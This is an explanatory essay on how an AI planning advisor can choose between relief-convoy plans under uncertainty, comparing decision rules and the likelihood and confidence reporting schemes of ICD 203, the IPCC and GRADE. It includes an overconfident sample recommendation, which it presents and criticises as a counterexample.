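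Disclosure can also be used to shift blame. A supplier could write "road conditions may differ from those modelled" on every recommendation and point to it after any failure. People may shift blame without meaning to. Gandhi (2021) found in studies with 2,345 participants that premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. A team that built a simulator might list "extreme flooding" and never think of "we didn't ask anyone about the bridges". The leader of a premortem can counter this by asking everyone for at least one reason for the failure that was the team's own fault.

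Dewar and colleagues make planners responsible for finding changes that could threaten a plan and recommending responses, and leaders responsible for deciding which responses to carry out. For an AI advisor, the developers and analysts should answer for any gap they could have found with reasonable effort, even if a general caveat covers it. The agency's director should answer for a specific risk only if the advisor reported it in time to act, along with a possible response. The advisor would meet this standard if it reported, before the trucks left, that the simulator has no data on the northern bridge and that the district engineer can confirm by phone whether it is open.

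## One relief plan worked by every method, and how to choose between them

The methods can recommend different plans from the same facts, as a small invented example shows. The relief agency has to supply a cut-off town, and its advisor has found four plans:

- Plan A sends small trucks, a few over a bridge and most by a long hill road.
- Plan B puts more of the trucks on the bridge and adds some boats.
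- Plan C sends nearly everything by barge.
- Plan D sends heavy trucks over the bridge and uses no other route.

| Plan | Tonnes if all is normal | Tonnes if the bridge is closed | Tonnes if the river is low | Past runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 90 | 400 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| C | 120 | 110 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

The simulator predicts only the "normal" figures, because it doesn't include the bridge or the depth of the river. Field staff listed each plan's assumptions, then worked out the other two columns. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the two problems never happen together, since heavy rain closes the bridge and drought lowers the river.

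### What each method picks

| Method | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated tonnage | 90 | 100 | 120 | 150 | D |
| Best worst case (maximin) | 70 | 60 | 20 | 0 | A |
| Smallest maximum regret | 60 | 55 | 130 | 110 | B |
| Pessimism, with a penalty of 120/√n | 84 | 87.4 | 82.1 | No score | B |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1, chance of each plan | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | B or C |

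Robust optimization uses the maximin rule, here with the three conditions as the uncertainty set. The rule selects A because A delivers at least 70 tonnes under all three conditions.

Regret is the gap between what a plan delivers and what the best plan for those conditions would have delivered. If the river is low, D delivers 150 tonnes and B delivers 95, so B's regret is 55. In the other two conditions B's regret is 50, so its maximum regret is 55, the smallest of the four plans. The minimax regret rule chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is B. Manski (2025) applies it to public policy in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

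Regret can still separate plans in some cases where maximin can't. Suppose staff add a storm that stops every delivery. Every plan's worst case is now 0, so maximin ranks them all equally, however much the agency knows about the bridge. Regret in the storm is also 0 for every plan, so B still wins on regret. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that in a broad class of problems where data only partly reveal which treatment is better, a maximin decision-maker does best by ignoring all the data.

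But minimax regret can depend on plans that nobody would choose. If the agency removes D from the list because it has never been tried, the maximum regrets become 40 for A, 50 for B and 75 for C. The rule now picks A instead of B, although nothing about A or B has changed.

The pessimistic planner subtracts 120/√n tonnes, where n is the number of past runs. That is 6 tonnes for A, 12.6 for B and 37.9 for C. D has no runs, so the planner excludes it. B ranks first as long as the numerator, here 120, is between about 95 and 180. Below that range C ranks first, and above it A does.

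For the quantilizer, past practice is 80% A, 18% B and 2% C. The top tenth contains all of C's 2% and 8 percentage points of B's 18%. Multiplying these shares by ten gives C a 20% chance and B an 80% chance, with an average of 104 tonnes in the simulator.

These rules use different information. Pessimism and quantilization use the normal figures and the number of past runs, but ignore what happens if the bridge closes. Maximin and minimax regret use all three conditions, but treat D's untested 150 as if it were as reliable as A's 90. None of them uses the probability that the bridge is open.

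### Why three wins for B prove little

B is the best plan by regret and by pessimism, and the quantilizer usually picks it. An agency might count these results as three reasons to choose B, even though, if the tonnages in the table are right, no set of probabilities for the three conditions gives B the highest average.

Suppose the agency can split its fleet among the plans and each part delivers in proportion to its size. Putting 80% into A, 5% into C and 15% into D would deliver 100.5 tonnes in normal conditions, 61.5 with the bridge closed and 95.5 with a low river. B delivers 100, 60 and 95. The split delivers slightly more in all three conditions, so whatever the probabilities are, at least one of A, C and D must have a higher average than B.

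The case for B therefore rests on distrust of the figures for C and D, since C's come from only ten runs and D's from none. That is a good reason to choose B, but only the pessimist relies on it. Minimax regret leads to B when those figures are taken at face value.

A has the highest average only if the chance of normal conditions is below about 19%. An agency that picks A should either believe the chance is that low or have a reason to care much more about the worst outcome than the average.

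Splitting the fleet can also beat the best single plan under the cautious rules. With 82% in A and 18% in C, the worst case rises from 70 tonnes to 77. With 85% in A and 15% in D, the maximum regret falls from 55 to 51. In theory, a lottery between plans gives the same figures on average, and *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* notes that randomizing can improve performance on minimax regret. For a single delivery, splitting the trucks is better than a lottery because the town gets the 77 tonnes instead of a chance at 110. Sending trucks by D's route would also give the agency its first records of that plan.

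### What one phone call is worth

Once staff have reported that the plans depend on the bridge and the river, the agency can ask how likely the bridge is to be closed and the river to be low. Suppose the river cannot be low and the bridge is open with probability p. D then delivers 150p tonnes on average and C delivers 110 + 10p, while A and B deliver less than C. D has the highest average only if p is above 110/140, or about 79%.

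If the agency puts p at 70%, C averages 117 tonnes and D averages 105. But suppose it can phone the district engineer first. It would then send D if the bridge is open and C if it is closed, for an average of

0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 110 = 138 tonnes.

The call is worth 21 tonnes. Without it, no decision rule can reach 138 tonnes, because choosing a rule doesn't reveal whether the bridge is open. Even an inspection that delayed the convoy would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the delivery by less than 21 tonnes.

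The river gauge matters if the agency has ruled out D. With the bridge open, C averages more than B if a low river is less than 21% likely. At 20%, C averages 100 tonnes and B averages 99, so choosing C over B adds 1 tonne. Reading the gauge before choosing raises the average to 115 tonnes, 15 more than C alone.

These figures depend on the simulator's tonnages as well as the probabilities. If D would actually deliver 120 tonnes over an open bridge instead of 150, its average would never exceed C's, and the call would not help with this choice.

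### Averaging over simulators

Sometimes nobody can check, and the agency has to act on uncertain probabilities. Suppose it now has two simulators that include both problems. One predicts dry weather and gives an 80% chance of normal conditions, a 10% chance of a closed bridge and a 10% chance of a low river. The other predicts rain and gives chances of 30%, 60% and 10%.

The standard approach, expected utility, gives each simulator a weight and averages. With 70% on the dry simulator and 30% on the wet one, the results are:

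| Plan | Dry simulator | Wet simulator | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 78 | 85 | 78 |
| B | 95.5 | 75.5 | 89.5 | 75.5 |
| C | 109 | 104 | 107.5 | 104 |
| D | 135 | 60 | 112.5 | 60 |

D has the highest average. An agency that chooses by average can still be cautious by changing how it values outcomes. If the town needs 60 tonnes to avoid hunger, the agency might count each tonne of shortfall twice. D's average then drops to 97.5 and C's to 103.5, so the agency would choose C.

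The last column shows maxmin expected utility, which scores each plan by its lowest average under any simulator. Plan C ranks first under this rule. It is less conservative than plain maximin, under which A ranked first, because it weights the three conditions by their probabilities and takes the worst case only across the simulators' different probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed which principles lead to this rule. Suppose one contract delivers 100 tonnes if the bridge is open and nothing otherwise, and another delivers 100 tonnes only if it is closed. Someone who doesn't know the odds may rate the contracts equally but prefer to toss a coin between them, since the coin gives a 50% chance of 100 tonnes whether or not the bridge is open. Gilboa and Schmeidler's main principle allows this preference, which expected utility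 rules out. They also require that mixing each of two plans with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which plan is preferred. Anyone who accepts these principles and a few standard ones acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each plan by its expected utility under the distribution that is worst for it.

The theorem doesn't say which distributions belong in the set. Kuhn and colleagues describe this theory as a foundation for distributionally robust optimization.

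### When every simulator may be wrong

Choosing the worse of two simulators still assumes that one of them, or some blend of them, is right. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate doubt about which model to believe, called ambiguity, from doubt about whether any given model is accurate, called misspecification. For misspecification they borrow from robust control, a branch of engineering. The planner starts from a reference distribution q but considers every other distribution p, at a price:

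score = the minimum over p of [average tonnage under p + λR(p‖q)].

R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. The price λ (lambda) expresses trust in the reference. A high λ makes departures expensive, so the score stays near the ordinary average. A low λ lets the planner consider much worse distributions. If condition i has probability qᵢ and tonnage xᵢ, the score works out as

−λ ln Σqᵢ exp(−xᵢ/λ).

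With the weighted average of the two simulators as the reference (65% normal, 25% bridge closed, 10% river low), the scores are:

| Plan | λ = 1,000 | λ = 100 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| B | 89.4 | 87.9 | 80.7 |
| C | 107.1 | 101.9 | 64.7 |
| D | 110.3 | 87.4 | 27.7 |

The choice moves from D to C to A as trust in the reference falls. Most people won't know what a λ of 20 means, but the planner can translate it into probabilities. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* follows the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1952 that a cautious decision-maker should check whether the worst-case probabilities are believable. At λ = 100, the score for D uses a 60% chance that the bridge is closed instead of 25%, which an engineer might accept. At λ = 20, the score for C uses a 93% chance that the river is low instead of 10%. If nobody believes that, λ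 is too low, and the agency shouldn't reject C because of that score.

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues combine the two kinds of doubt in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). Their planner has several models with a scientific basis and suspects that all of them are wrong. It therefore also considers distributions with no such basis, and penalizes each one according to its distance from the nearest model. They call these extra distributions a "protective belt". With both simulators in the set and λ = 100, C scores 98.9 and A comes second with 77.5. Maxmin expected utility gave C 104, so the belt lowers its score by another 5 tonnes. As λ grows without limit, the belt disappears and the rule becomes maxmin expected utility.

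Like an ambiguity set based on the same divergence, the belt excludes anything to which every model assigns zero probability, whatever the value of λ. So if every simulator leaves out a bridge, someone still has to report it.

### Starting from what the town needs

An agency that can't say how wrong its simulator might be may still know what the town needs. Info-gap theory starts from that requirement. In a set of answers to common questions about the theory, Ben-Haim (2010) explains that it asks how wrong the best guess can be before the result becomes unacceptable. For a single plan, the formula in Ben-Haim's lecture notes amounts to

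robustness = (estimated tonnage − required tonnage) / error scale.

Using the pessimistic planner's penalties as error scales gives:

| Tonnes required | A | B | C | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | A |
| 85 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | B |
| 95 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | C |

A is best if the town needs less than about 81 tonnes, B if it needs between 81 and 90, and C if it needs more than 90. A desperate agency may therefore be right to choose a less proven plan. If 90 tonnes would leave people without food, A's long record is only evidence that it will probably fail. D has no robustness because there are no runs to limit its error.

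Critics say that info-gap is maximin under another name. Ben-Haim accepts that, for any info-gap choice, there is a size of uncertainty at which maximin would choose the same plan. In practice, though, the user has to supply a limit on the errors for maximin and an acceptable result for info-gap, which a field officer can often state more easily.

In some conditions the most robust plan is also the one most likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody can calculate the probability. This is true here if every plan's error follows the same bell curve, widened or narrowed by that plan's error scale. It may not be true when errors have different shapes. For example, a plan that depends on a bridge either works or doesn't, so its error doesn't follow a bell curve. Info-gap also measures errors from the best guess, so if that guess doesn't account for the bridge, the robustness score won't either.

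### The best case for averaging

Averaging keeps plans consistent as news arrives, while worst-case reasoning may not. Suppose the agency is sure that the bridge has a 20% chance of being closed, but the chance of a low river could be anything from 0 to 50%. Tomorrow morning a gauge will show whether the river is low, and the convoy leaves after that. Today the agency compares two rules by their worst average:

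- Send D whatever the gauge shows. The average is 0.8 × 150 = 120 tonnes, whatever the chance of a low river.
- Send D if the river is low and C if it isn't. The worst average is 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 120 = 118 tonnes, which occurs if there was never any chance of a low river.

The agency decides on D. The next morning, the gauge shows that the river is not low. If a low river was 50% likely, ruling it out doubles the chance that the bridge is closed, to 40%. D's worst average is now 90 tonnes and C's is 116, so the agency switches to C. It has followed the rule it rejected the day before, although it had planned for this reading. An agency that foresaw this would prefer not to read the gauge, because it could then send D and count on an average of 120 tonnes.

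An agency that uses one probability for each condition avoids this. The plan it picks today for a given gauge reading is still the best one when that reading arrives, and free information never lowers its expected result.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, build a general case against worst-case reasoning from such examples. They start with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Maxmin expected utility fits both choices, but no single assignment of probabilities does, because the first choice implies that black is likelier than red and the second implies the reverse.

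Al-Najjar and Weinstein then let such a person pay a fee to win 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the person bets on black or red. Someone who sticks to the best advance plan pays a fee of 3 and later bets on red, but refuses a fee above 3.33 and later bets on black. The available bets are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on money already spent. In other versions, people who follow the rule refuse free information or end up with a bet that is certain to pay less than one they could have had.

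Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that nobody can combine complete freedom in how to treat unknown odds, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that one never wants to change. Giving up one is a trade-off and need not be irrational. On this view, the agency that avoids the gauge still values the information but values commitment more. If the director could sign a binding order to send D, the agency could read the gauge without risking its plan.

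Siniscalchi also describes a popular compromise by Epstein and Schneider, which restricts the set of probabilities so that such reversals can't occur. In this example, the agency would allow the chance of a closed bridge, once a low river is ruled out, to be anything from 20% to 40%, whatever it believes about the river. D's worst average is then 90 both today and tomorrow, so the agency plans on C for a normal reading from the start. The drawback is extra caution, since the agency had been sure the chance was 20%.

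The objection matters most for plans with many later decisions and has little force for a single convoy that can't turn back. An agency that still wants worst-case protection should score complete rules, such as "if the gauge shows this, do that", decide in advance whether it will keep to them, and be suspicious of any result that makes free information look harmful.

### The best case for the worst case

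Averaging requires weights, and the agency may have no good source for them. D beat C with a weight of 70% on the dry simulator, but C wins if that weight is below 63%. If one analyst would choose 70% and another 55%, the recommended plan depends on which of them set up the software.

Averaging can also let one flawed simulator determine which plan is chosen. If the dry simulator left out the bridge and gave D 150 tonnes in every condition, D's average would rise from 112.5 to 123. Under the worst-case rule, one simulator that includes the bridge is enough to reject D. But that rule is just as prone to the opposite error, because one absurdly pessimistic simulator can rule out every good plan. Adding simulators can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it, so someone has to check that each one is believable.

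Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own explanation of Ellsberg's puzzle also offers some support for worst-case reasoning. They suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds because in ordinary life someone may have rigged them, and then misapply the habit to an urn that nobody can rig. In defense, an opponent often can rig the odds. If an enemy can destroy the bridge, choosing D gives the enemy a reason to destroy it, and the bridge's peacetime record is a poor guide. An optimizer working with a flawed simulator is an intermediate case, because nobody wants the plan to fail but the search selects for plans whose faults the simulator misses.

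Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which people, and even rhesus macaques, avoid gambles with unknown odds. Those studies show that the aversion is common, but a public agency choosing a method needs a reason to think the aversion leads to better decisions.

Averaging seems the better default when the weights come from a track record, such as how well each simulator predicted past floods. The worst case should count for more when the weights are guesses, an opponent can affect the outcome, or a failure can't be repaired.

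### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method to rely on | For the cut-off town | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranges of error are known | Robust optimization | Compare the plans' worst results within the ranges | The plan fails just outside them |
| There are large records of similar cases | Pessimism, or averaging over simulators that have predicted well | Mark down C for having only 10 runs | Conditions have changed since the records |
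| Past practice is trusted but the simulator isn't | Quantilization, or a few plans drawn from practice for a person to choose from | Choose between B and C | Past practice shares the flaw |
| The situation is new | Reporting what is missing, cheap checks, small trials and reserves | Phone the engineer and send a few trucks by D's route | Nobody thinks of the real problem |
| The harm would be irreversible | A worst-case limit on that harm, and delay where possible | Reject any plan that could leave the town short of food | The limit rules out every plan |

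Most real decisions fit several rows, so the agency has to combine methods. It makes sense to start by identifying what the simulator leaves out, because every later score depends on it, and then to make any easy check that could change the plan. Next, the agency can rule out plans that exceed the limits on irreversible harm and score the rest by their average, with a penalty for sparse records. Finally, it can see whether maximin, minimax regret or different weights would change the choice. If they would, the decision-maker should hear which assumption makes the difference.

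The agency should fix the order of these steps before it sees any scores. Striking out D before calculating regret gives A, and striking it out afterwards gives B, so an analyst who can choose the order can get either plan. Combining methods can also count the same uncertainty twice. If the records include days when the bridge was closed, their scatter already reflects that risk, so the agency shouldn't apply both a penalty based on the scatter and a separate allowance for closure.

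Suppose the town needs at least 60 tonnes to prevent deaths. C and D fall short of this minimum, and B meets it exactly. If the agency also subtracts the penalty for thin records, B's figure with the bridge closed falls to 47 tonnes and only A passes, with 64. The agency should apply the penalty when lives depend on the minimum, so it should plan on A. If the engineer then confirms that the bridge is open and will stay open, both plans meet the minimum. B averages more than A after the penalties unless a low river is more than 67% likely, so the agency should switch to B.

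## Writing the recommendation

The director who has to approve the convoy won't read the calculations behind plan A, and may read only half of a one-page summary. So the page should start with what the director needs in order to act, followed by what might change the decision:

1. The action, and the deadline for approving it.
2. The expected result with a range, after correcting for the way the search picked the plan.
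3. The assumptions the plan depends on, and what happens if each one fails.
4. Where the evidence stops, such as a road that no earlier convoy has used.
5. The best alternative, and what would make it the better choice.
6. The signposts to watch, and the last moment at which the agency can change course.
7. The choices of values that the analyst made, such as how much average tonnage to give up for a better worst case.

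US intelligence analysts follow rules that cover much of this list. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, requires them to put the main message first, explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong, assess plausible alternatives, name signs that would change their judgment, and point out when a judgment differs from an earlier one. An AI advisor that recommends a different route than it did the day before should also point out the change.

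ICD 203 has little on the action itself or on values because US intelligence agencies don't make policy recommendations, as ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* explains. Medical guidelines do recommend actions, and in *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt and colleagues (2025) ask guideline writers to make clear the values behind each recommendation. If the agency's analysts decided that 60 tonnes is the least the town can accept, the director should be able to see that and disagree.

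People take a 10% chance of dying as worse news than a 90% chance of surviving, so *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) suggests reporting both.

### Why likelihood and confidence need separate statements

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that probability is. Suppose the bridge stayed open in 7 of 10 recorded floods, or in 700 of 1,000. The estimated chance that it will stay open this time is 70% either way, but one more flood that closes the bridge would lower the estimate to 64% with the shorter record and only to 69.9% with the longer one. The agency can treat the two estimates alike if it is choosing tonight's route by its average result, but if it has only the shorter record, it should look for more records before deciding whether to build a permanent depot on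 the far bank.

A sentence such as "We have high confidence that the bridge is likely to be open" blurs confidence and likelihood. Some readers will take it to mean a 70% chance that the bridge is open, and others 95%. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The likelihood and confidence ratings are still connected. An internal National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, gives two examples about imaginary countries. An analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence. It would make no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

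Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating the certainty of a cause and its effect separately. Plan D will almost certainly deliver nothing if the bridge closes, but whether the bridge will close is much less certain. A single rating for "plan D may fail" would hide how well the agency understands the consequence of a closure.

### Three established schemes

ICD 203 and the IPCC's guidance note both define words for likelihood, but the definitions differ.

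| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
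| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The ICD 203 bands don't overlap, but most of the IPCC's do, so an outcome with a 99% chance is also "likely" in the IPCC's sense. A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC scale, and an 85% chance is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" under the IPCC scale. Because the same word can mean different probabilities, an advisor should print the number beside it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer numbers when there is enough information to give them.

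ICD 203 mentions the logic and evidence behind a judgment and the analyst's understanding of the topic as bases for confidence, but it doesn't explain what separates high confidence from moderate. The National Intelligence University found that most agencies used three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to source quality, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. ODNI lists June 2023 as the directive's latest revision.

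IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement mean higher confidence, but there is no fixed formula, and the levels aren't probabilities. Authors should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, so they needn't state the confidence as well. A planner that uses this scheme has to be careful about treating agreement between simulators as support, since they may share the same errors.

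The IPCC has not replaced the 2010 note. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) still rely on it in *Background material*, an IPCC workshop paper that the panel has not endorsed. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood reports criticism that authors applied the note's scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

Skea and colleagues also write that AI can't assign these ratings, because they require human judgment and sometimes unpublished knowledge. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people can test an AI's ratings against outcomes. But it is a good reason to have an AI advisor draft a confidence level with an explanation and a named person approve it.

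GRADE, a system for medical guidelines, rates the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence-Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer* defines four levels of certainty:

| Certainty | How close the true effect is to the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | Close |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly very different |
| Low | Possibly very different |
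| Very low | Probably very different |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts with a low one. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers lower the rating for bias, imprecision, conflicting results, indirect evidence or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a large effect or an effect that grows with the dose. The evidence for the AI Clinician's sepsis treatments came from doctors' records, so it would start with a low rating.

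A recommendation is either strong or conditional (also called weak), and either for or against an action. Nearly everyone would follow a strong recommendation, whereas informed people may reasonably choose differently when a recommendation is conditional. Guyatt and colleagues reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

The relief agency could use the same two ratings. Phoning the engineer deserves a strong recommendation even though the evidence about the bridge is poor, because the call takes almost no effort and could prevent a disaster. Plan A deserves only a conditional recommendation, since some directors would accept more risk for a larger average delivery.

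*Executive summary of the guideline for prescribing opioid analgesics for chronic non-cancer pain* (2025), from the Japan Society of Pain Clinicians, uses a short code for strength and certainty so that doctors can see both at a glance. A 1A is a strong recommendation with high certainty, and a 2C is a weak one with low certainty. US defense intelligence tried a similar code in 1976, with percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped it.

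GRADE has changed the most recently of the three schemes. *Core GRADE 7* is part of a seven-part series that the medical journal *BMJ* published in 2025. The GRADE Book, available since 2024, is replacing the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*.

### When the simulators disagree

The agency's dry-weather simulator puts the chance of a closed bridge at 10% and its wet-weather simulator puts it at 60%, which gives 25% on the weighted average used earlier. Tonight's rain will show which simulator to trust, so the director's estimate may change a lot before morning. The average would also be 25% if both simulators gave 25%, but then tonight's rain might not change the estimate at all.

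An average can also hide disagreement about a quantity. Suppose one simulator predicts that the convoy will take 3 days and the other predicts 7. Each prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 day, and the agency trusts both equally. The average is 5 days. The total variance is the variance within each simulator plus the variance between their predictions:

1 + 4 = 5.

The standard deviation is therefore about 2.2 days. A report of "5 days, plus or minus 1" leaves out the second term. That range would contain the result only 16% of the time, rather than the roughly 68% readers would expect, even if one of the simulators is exactly right. A wider range would still be centered on 5 days, which is an unlikely result in both simulators, so "about 3 days if the road is dry, or 7 if it is muddy" is more useful.

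The advisor should give each simulator one line stating its result and the assumption that distinguishes it from the others. The advisor can then give a weighted average, with the weights and the name of the person who chose them. The report should also name the observation that would show which simulator is closer to the truth.

The actual outcome can fall below the lowest result or above the highest, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. They ask authors to explain what determines the ends of a range and, where appropriate, to give a probability for outcomes outside it. They also suggest that each author write down an estimate before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Developers can take the same precaution by saving each simulator's prediction before anyone adjusts it to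 match the others.

### When to decline to rank, or to check first

Sometimes the advisor shouldn't rank the plans. Two plans may differ by less than the error in the comparison, or their ranking may depend on something nobody can estimate, such as whether a militia will let trucks through. The choice may also depend on values. If one plan delivers more food in total and another reaches the most remote villages, a better simulator won't settle which is right.

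The advisor can still give the director what it knows. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six levels of precision, and ask authors to use the most informative one that the evidence supports:

- what governs the outcome, and which signs to watch
- whether the effect is positive or negative
- its rough order of magnitude
- a range
- a probability
- a full probability distribution

Even if the agency can't estimate how much mud will slow the trucks, it may still know that mud will slow heavy trucks more than light ones. That could be enough to rule out plan D.

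Medical guidelines don't have to make a firm recommendation. MAGICapp's *The GRADE handbook* has separate categories for making no recommendation and for recommending a treatment only in research. A research-only recommendation is like sending a few trucks on an untested route. The Japanese opioid guideline gives no recommendation level when its writers can't reach a clear view.

Declining can also be a way to avoid blame. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. If the advisor doesn't rank the plans, someone will still have to choose one before the convoy leaves, and will probably do so out of habit. So an advisor that declines should list the plans it can rule out and say what it would do if the director had to decide immediately.

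Checking first is the right advice when the answer could change the choice, will arrive in time and is worth more than the delay loses. The call to the engineer was worth 21 tonnes if the answer was certain to be correct. If the engineer is right only 90% of the time, the call is worth 15.6 tonnes. At about 61% it is worth nothing, because the agency would do equally well by ignoring the answer.

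When a planner recommends checking something first, it should include a deadline for the check and a default, such as "Phone the engineer by 18:00, and if nobody answers, send plan A." Without a default, an unanswered call could delay the food.

### The same advice, written twice

Here is an overconfident recommendation for the cut-off town:

> Our AI advisor compared 1.2 million plans and found the optimal one. Plan D will deliver 150 tonnes, 25% more than the next-best plan. In 10,000 simulated runs, deliveries ranged from 146 to 154 tonnes and 97.3% of convoys arrived on time. We have high confidence that plan D is very likely to succeed. Please approve it now.
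>
> Note: actual conditions may differ from those modelled.

A sound version takes about 200 words:

> We recommend sending the small trucks (plan A) at 06:00 on Tuesday, unless the district engineer confirms by 18:00 on Monday that the bridge is open and will stay open. In that case, we recommend plan B. Plan A should deliver about 84 tonnes, or 64 if the bridge closes, and the town needs 60 to prevent deaths. We lowered the raw estimates of 90 and 70 to allow for error. We have high confidence in the 84 tonnes if the roads are open, because crews have run plan A 400 times. Plan B should deliver about 3 tonnes more than plan A if the bridge is open, but might deliver only 47 if it is closed. The estimated chance of a closed bridge is 10% in the simulator that assumes dry weather and 60% in the one that assumes rain, and we have low confidence in both figures. The delivery estimates also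 assume that the hill road is open, but our simulators don't include landslides and nobody has checked the road since Friday. We recommend recalling the convoy if the lead driver reports a landslide, but the trucks can't turn round after the fork, which they reach at about 09:00. Plans C and D might deliver more on average, but we ruled them out because either could leave the town short of 60 tonnes. You may weigh that risk differently.

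Because of the optimizer's curse, the size of the search (1.2 million) is partly a reason to doubt the plan, but the first version opens with it as if it were evidence in the plan's favor. The second version opens with an action, a time and the one fact that would change the advice.

The 150 tonnes is a raw score for a plan that no crew has run. The 84 tonnes already includes a reduction for error, and the director can compare it with the 60 tonnes the town needs, a figure the first version leaves out.

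The range of 146 to 154 tonnes covers only chance variation inside a simulator that doesn't model the bridge. Ten thousand runs measure that simulator's on-time rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but they give no information about the bridge. The second version gives a separate figure for a closed bridge and shows that the simulators give different probabilities of a closure.

"High confidence that plan D is very likely to succeed" mixes a confidence rating with a probability rating and gives no reason for either. In the second version, the planner gives the probabilities first, then rates its confidence in separate sentences, where it can cite 400 past runs as the reason for the high rating.

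The first version includes the next-best plan only to make D look good. The second covers when B would be the better choice, what to watch for after the trucks leave, and how long the director has to call them back.

The note at the end of the first version could apply to any plan, and it comes after the request for approval. The second version mentions landslides while the director is still reading about the plan, so someone can send a scout up the hill road.

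Finally, calling the plan "optimal" hides the decision to rank plans by tonnage in normal conditions. In the second version, the planner says it gave up some average tonnage for safety and leaves the director free to choose differently.

### How to spot a bad report

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| False precision | The figure has more digits than the records can support |
| Blanket hedging | The caveat would fit any plan, or nearly every report has the same confidence rating |
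| Caveats after the decision point | The warning is below the approval line, or arrives after the trucks have left |
| A range covering only random variation | The report gives the number of runs but names only one simulator |
| Doubt lost on the way up | The summary sounds surer than the page it came from |

A reviewer can often catch false precision by asking how many real cases a number is based on. If 48 of 50 past convoys arrived on time, the observed rate is 96%, but the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 86% to 99%. A figure of 97.3% can't come from 50 convoys, because each one counts for 2 percentage points, so it probably came from the simulator.

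To check for blanket hedging, the reviewer can ask what result would show that the statement was wrong. No outcome could do that for "Conditions may differ." A single flood can't disprove "The bridge has a 10% chance of closing" either, but after fifty such forecasts the agency can check whether closures followed about 10% of them.

To test a range, the reviewer changes one structural assumption and runs the plan again. If the reviewer assumes the bridge is closed, plan D drops from 150 tonnes to 0, far outside the range in the report. Late caveats are easier to find. The reviewer notes when the director has to commit and checks whether each warning comes early enough to act on before then.

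Caveats are most easily lost when several people summarize a report in turn. If each of three summaries has a 20% chance of dropping a caveat, it survives all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). In the case of the Chinese ship, a single rewrite seems to have been enough to hide that the chatbot was guessing. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility make it harder for analysts to sustain restraint.

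ICD 203's rule that likelihood and confidence level go in separate sentences may make the confidence level more likely to be lost, because a hurried editor can keep the first and cut the second. The safest place for the most important doubt is inside the instruction. An editor who shortens "Send plan A unless the engineer confirms that the bridge will stay open" has to cut the condition deliberately. The analyst who wrote the instruction should see the shorter version before it goes to the director.

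## Whether an AI's stated confidence can be trusted, and how people act on it

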